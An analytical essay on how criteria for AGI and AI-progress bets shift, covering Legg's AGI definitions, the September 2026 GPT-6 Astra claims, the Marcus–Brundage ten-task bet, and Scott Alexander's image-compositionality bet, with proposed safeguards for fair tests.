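Legg and Marcus had agreed on a definition without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg has since given the two readings separate names. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after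 minimal AGI. The separate names let someone announce the easier achievement without seeming to claim the harder one.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

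In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He said that people have their own definitions, and that either Astra or the model just before or after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That last claim is about public opinion, so it could be tested with a survey but not with a benchmark.

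Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived, congratulated OpenAI, and said that another 400,000 of the chips used to train such models were coming online. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang said in March that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but didn't mention this in September. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra's ability to do this is hypothetical until someone builds such a company with an AI model or an AI agent does so alone. Huang may have changed his criterion or just not repeated it, and the post is too short to show which. As Marcus pointed out, Huang also had a financial interest in the announcement because Nvidia sells the chips.

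#### Marcus's reply

Marcus published a "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" on the day of its release. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion started by the forum user gleem, reproduces its main points. Marcus called Astra impressive but said that its success on the ARC-AGI games did not prove it was AGI, and that he expected plenty of problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He wanted to see whether it could make progress on the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them.

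That remark may be true, but the bet uses a different standard, which counts a task as done if AI could do it on a modest budget, even if nobody has tried. Nobody seems to have properly tested Astra on the ten tasks, so the lack of known successes is weak evidence about what it could do. AI can probably do the novel task. But Marcus labelled the post very tentative, so one remark in brackets shouldn't carry too much weight.

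When Huang made his announcement, Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The criticism was fair, and it applies to Brockman's remarks too.

#### Did Marcus move the bar?

*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, made the same criticism of Marcus. It noted that he had helped to write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, "but then shifted the debate" to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

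| Year | Standard | Claim under test | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Any three of five tasks | AGI will arrive by 2029 | Many ordinary adults |
| Early 2024 | Any intellectual work that any human can do | AI will be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | No single person |
| End of 2024 | Any eight of ten tasks | AI will show strong evidence of generality by the end of 2027 | Probably no single person |
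| 2025 | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A system is AGI | Some well-educated adults |

Marcus published the ten tasks before the definition, and almost two years before anyone had seen Astra, so he didn't design them to exclude it. He did raise the standard in 2024, at first with good reason, because Musk had made a stronger claim that could only be tested by comparing AI with the best people. But in their bet, Marcus and Brundage then used the prize-calibre tasks as evidence of generality, which is different from matching the best people. They acknowledged combining the two when they described their sources as criteria for AGI "and intelligence on par with leading humans".

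The new list of tasks in his bet with Brundage is the closest Marcus came to making the criteria harder just as AI was about to meet them. Within weeks of the bet, forecasters on Metaculus thought it almost certain that AI would do more than two of the 2022 tasks before 2030. But the bet kept all four of the non-physical tasks from 2022, so Marcus wasn't discarding them as AI got closer to doing them. Brundage also agreed to the new list, although a harder list made him more likely to lose.

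Forrester has a stronger case about how Marcus used the tasks in September 2026. A system's failure to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay is poor evidence against a claim that AGI has arrived, because nearly every adult would fail too. Marcus had signed the educated-adult definition, and he would have done better to ask Huang for Astra's score on it.

Mixing the two standards confused other people as well. Roytburg presented the ten tasks as a way to make the educated-adult definition concrete, and wrote that a well-educated adult can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, although very few can.

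#### Two other definitions

Forrester published its own definition of AGI in August 2025, 13 months before it declared that AGI had arrived, so nobody can reasonably accuse the firm of writing the definition to fit Astra. It described software that can act autonomously towards goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools.

Having a date doesn't make a criterion good. Forrester divided AGI into four stages. A system at the first stage, "competent AGI", works within a specific domain under close supervision, so it can count as artificial general intelligence without being very general or very independent. Forrester judged that Astra was "just barely over the thresholds" for two of the three abilities, because it lost what it had learned when a session ended. Forrester called the third, collaboration, "the thin leg". Another firm could have given Astra the same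 marks and concluded that it wasn't AGI.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Huang was entitled to his announcement because AGI has no agreed definition and so "is whatever you say it is". Thompson did not call Astra AGI himself, because he thought AGI must learn continuously, and a model like Astra stops learning when its training ends. He had raised this objection with Brockman before Astra's public announcement, so he wasn't reacting to its results.

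Brockman replied that where a system stores its memories, in the model itself or in written notes, was a detail as long as it learns and adapts to what people need. Researchers could test whether a system does this without agreeing on what AGI means, by giving the system and a new employee the same job for six months and comparing how much each improves.

### Changes to the lists

Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk required AI to do at least three of the five tasks. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. He wrote that three separate systems "would obviously not count as general".

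The addition made the offer harder to win, but it was a clarification. The original letter had already set the pass mark to test for generality, which three unrelated programs wouldn't show. The magazine article that Marcus (2022) wrote with Vivek Wadhwa a few days later also said that to count as AGI, "it would have to clear at least three" of the tasks, which suggests one system. The change also didn't put Musk at a disadvantage, since he had never accepted the offer.

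The requirement has varied since then. The bet with Brundage rules out ten completely separate systems but allows some tailoring for each task, which is looser than the 2024 wording.

Marcus returned to the stricter version when he predicted in 2025 that "no single system" would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI reliably solved none. The review *2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast correct and said that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four. Because the forecast allowed for four solved tasks and AI had solved at most one, it would have been correct under almost any reading of the rules. The reviewer called Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it harder to evaluate.

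The bet's text has changed in two places that affect what AI must do. In one, biographies and obituaries must now match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries. Marcus and Brundage call this a clarification. It does clarify the length, since "brief" could have meant two sentences or two pages. But the quality requirement makes the task harder, although probably not by much for a system that already writes well. The original wording asked for "engaging" work without obvious inventions, and the task belongs to the group that ordinary adults should be able to do. Few of them could write an obituary as well as a *Times* journalist.

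The amendment has no date, so we can't tell whether the bettors made it because AI was improving. It is harmless if they added it in January 2025 after a reader asked how long an obituary should be, but Brundage's supporters could reasonably complain if they added it after a system had produced some good short ones.

The other change, to the task of converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, mainly repairs a faulty test. The original wording required AI to handle "arbitrary" proofs. A modern proof may rely on results from hundreds of other papers that no one has converted, and an AI would have to convert all of those first, so no judge could have set a fair test. After Daniel Litt objected, the bettors limited the task to papers that stay close to existing formal libraries.

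Marcus and Brundage accurately describe this change as "softening/clarifying". The limit on the papers makes Brundage more likely to win, and Ernest Davis, who first framed the task, helped write it. A critic who only wanted to keep the task impossible would probably not have agreed to it. But the change is incomplete, because the number of extra pages a paper may require is still marked "TBA". A five-page limit would make a very different test from a 500-page limit, and as the deadline approaches, each side will find it easier to guess which limit it needs to win.

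### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader who goes by Vitor $100 that image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. The difficulty is combining the parts of a description correctly, which is known as compositionality. For example, when Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the model DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

They agreed on five such descriptions and a date, 1 June 2025. The best available model would draw ten pictures for each description. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, at least one picture was "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

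Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. By his own marking, Imagen got three of the five right, including a robot he accepted as a farmer because it was wearing a little hat. He marked another Google model, Parti, as getting two right, plus a third only on the 11th picture.

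His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had his professional data labellers look at the pictures. They accepted only one of the five. The basketball was more orange than red, and the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), gives the whole history:

| Date | Model | Who marked it | Correct out of five |
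|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

Alexander and Surge AI disagreed about the same pictures under the same written rule. Alexander hadn't changed the criterion in 2022, apart from the robots, but he had applied it generously to his own bet. Even an outside judge's strictness is hard to predict. Before the January 2024 verdict, prediction market users gave a 62% chance that Chen would grant Alexander the win, and some were furious when he didn't.

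The rule about ten pictures also helped Alexander a great deal. If a model gets each picture right only one time in ten, the chance of at least one correct picture in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With a 65% chance on each description, a model would get three or more of the five right about 77% of the time. If it had only one attempt at each description, its chance of getting three or more right would be under 1%. In a comment on Marcus's blog, someone who appears to be Vitor says that he noticed this soon after making the bet and thought the rule too generous, but wouldn't try to pull out over it. He kept to the terms despite this real fault in the test, which made his later criticism of it much easier to trust. The rule made no difference to the result, because ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try.

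#### What the win proved

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked the same model for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other odd characters. It failed four times in a row, giving the person two arms in one attempt.

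Marcus passes most of the checks, though his objection could look like the AI effect. He had argued in June 2022 that general ability mattered more than success on particular prompts, so he didn't invent the objection after losing an argument. He admitted that AI had met the old criterion, and he had separate evidence, the new pictures, that the bet had measured less than its winner claimed.

Alexander had enlarged his own claim. In 2022 he wrote that he didn't want to say Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality", but in 2025 he described the original bet as being about whether AI would "master" it. He also reported that the model still failed on a harder description he had written, with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper. The bet supports the smaller but still impressive claim that image generators improved enormously in three years at a task Vitor had thought would require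 a much more fundamental advance.

Marcus then offered a new bet, that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. As worded, the bet would be very hard for him to lose, because someone can usually write a longer description that defeats even a better model. He found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, so the bettors could make the bet fairer by giving several people an hour each and counting the failures they find. Human illustrators miscount legs too, so the bettors could also ask some to draw the same scenes.

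### Safeguards

These disputes suggest some precautions, though each has limits.

The easiest way to show whether criteria have moved is to publish their exact wording with a date. This let readers check Forrester's definition against Astra, and Marcus's complaint about Legg against what Marcus himself had written. But two people can accept the same dated sentence and mean different things by it, as Legg and Marcus did in 2022. Before they sign, each side should also describe the least impressive system that would pass. Legg and Marcus would probably have found their disagreement within a few minutes if they had done this.

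Naming an independent judge in advance also helps. Alexander and Vitor did this and settled their bet amicably, whereas Marcus and Brundage had not yet named judges for their ten tasks when they published their terms. But judges can become unavailable, as Alexander found when he could no longer reach Chen by the end of 2024, so a bet that lasts several years should have a reserve judge.

Sample passes and fails can show how strictly a judge should read the rule. Alexander and Vitor could have attached a picture of an orange basketball and said whether it counted as red. Samples work well for pictures, briefs and obituaries, but nobody can supply a near miss for every way a scientific discovery might fall short. Developers may also train on the samples, so the judges need fresh material for the test.

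A log of amendments should give the date of each change, the reason for it, which side it helps and whether both sides agreed. The bet's amendments are marked in the text, which is better than changing the wording silently, but most of these details are missing. Readers of a complete log could see that a change helped the person who proposed it, or that it came a week after a new model's release, but the log couldn't prove why that person proposed it.

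People who set a test should agree in advance on what evidence would show that it no longer works. For the five pictures, the bettors could have agreed to write five new descriptions on the final day and to discard the old set if a model did much worse on the new one. Vitor could then have checked whether training on the old descriptions had helped the model, and Alexander would have known that this objection wouldn't first come up after he had won. The rule would still have bound only the two of them. Marcus wasn't part of the bet, so he was free to say that it had been "a stupid bet" from the start.
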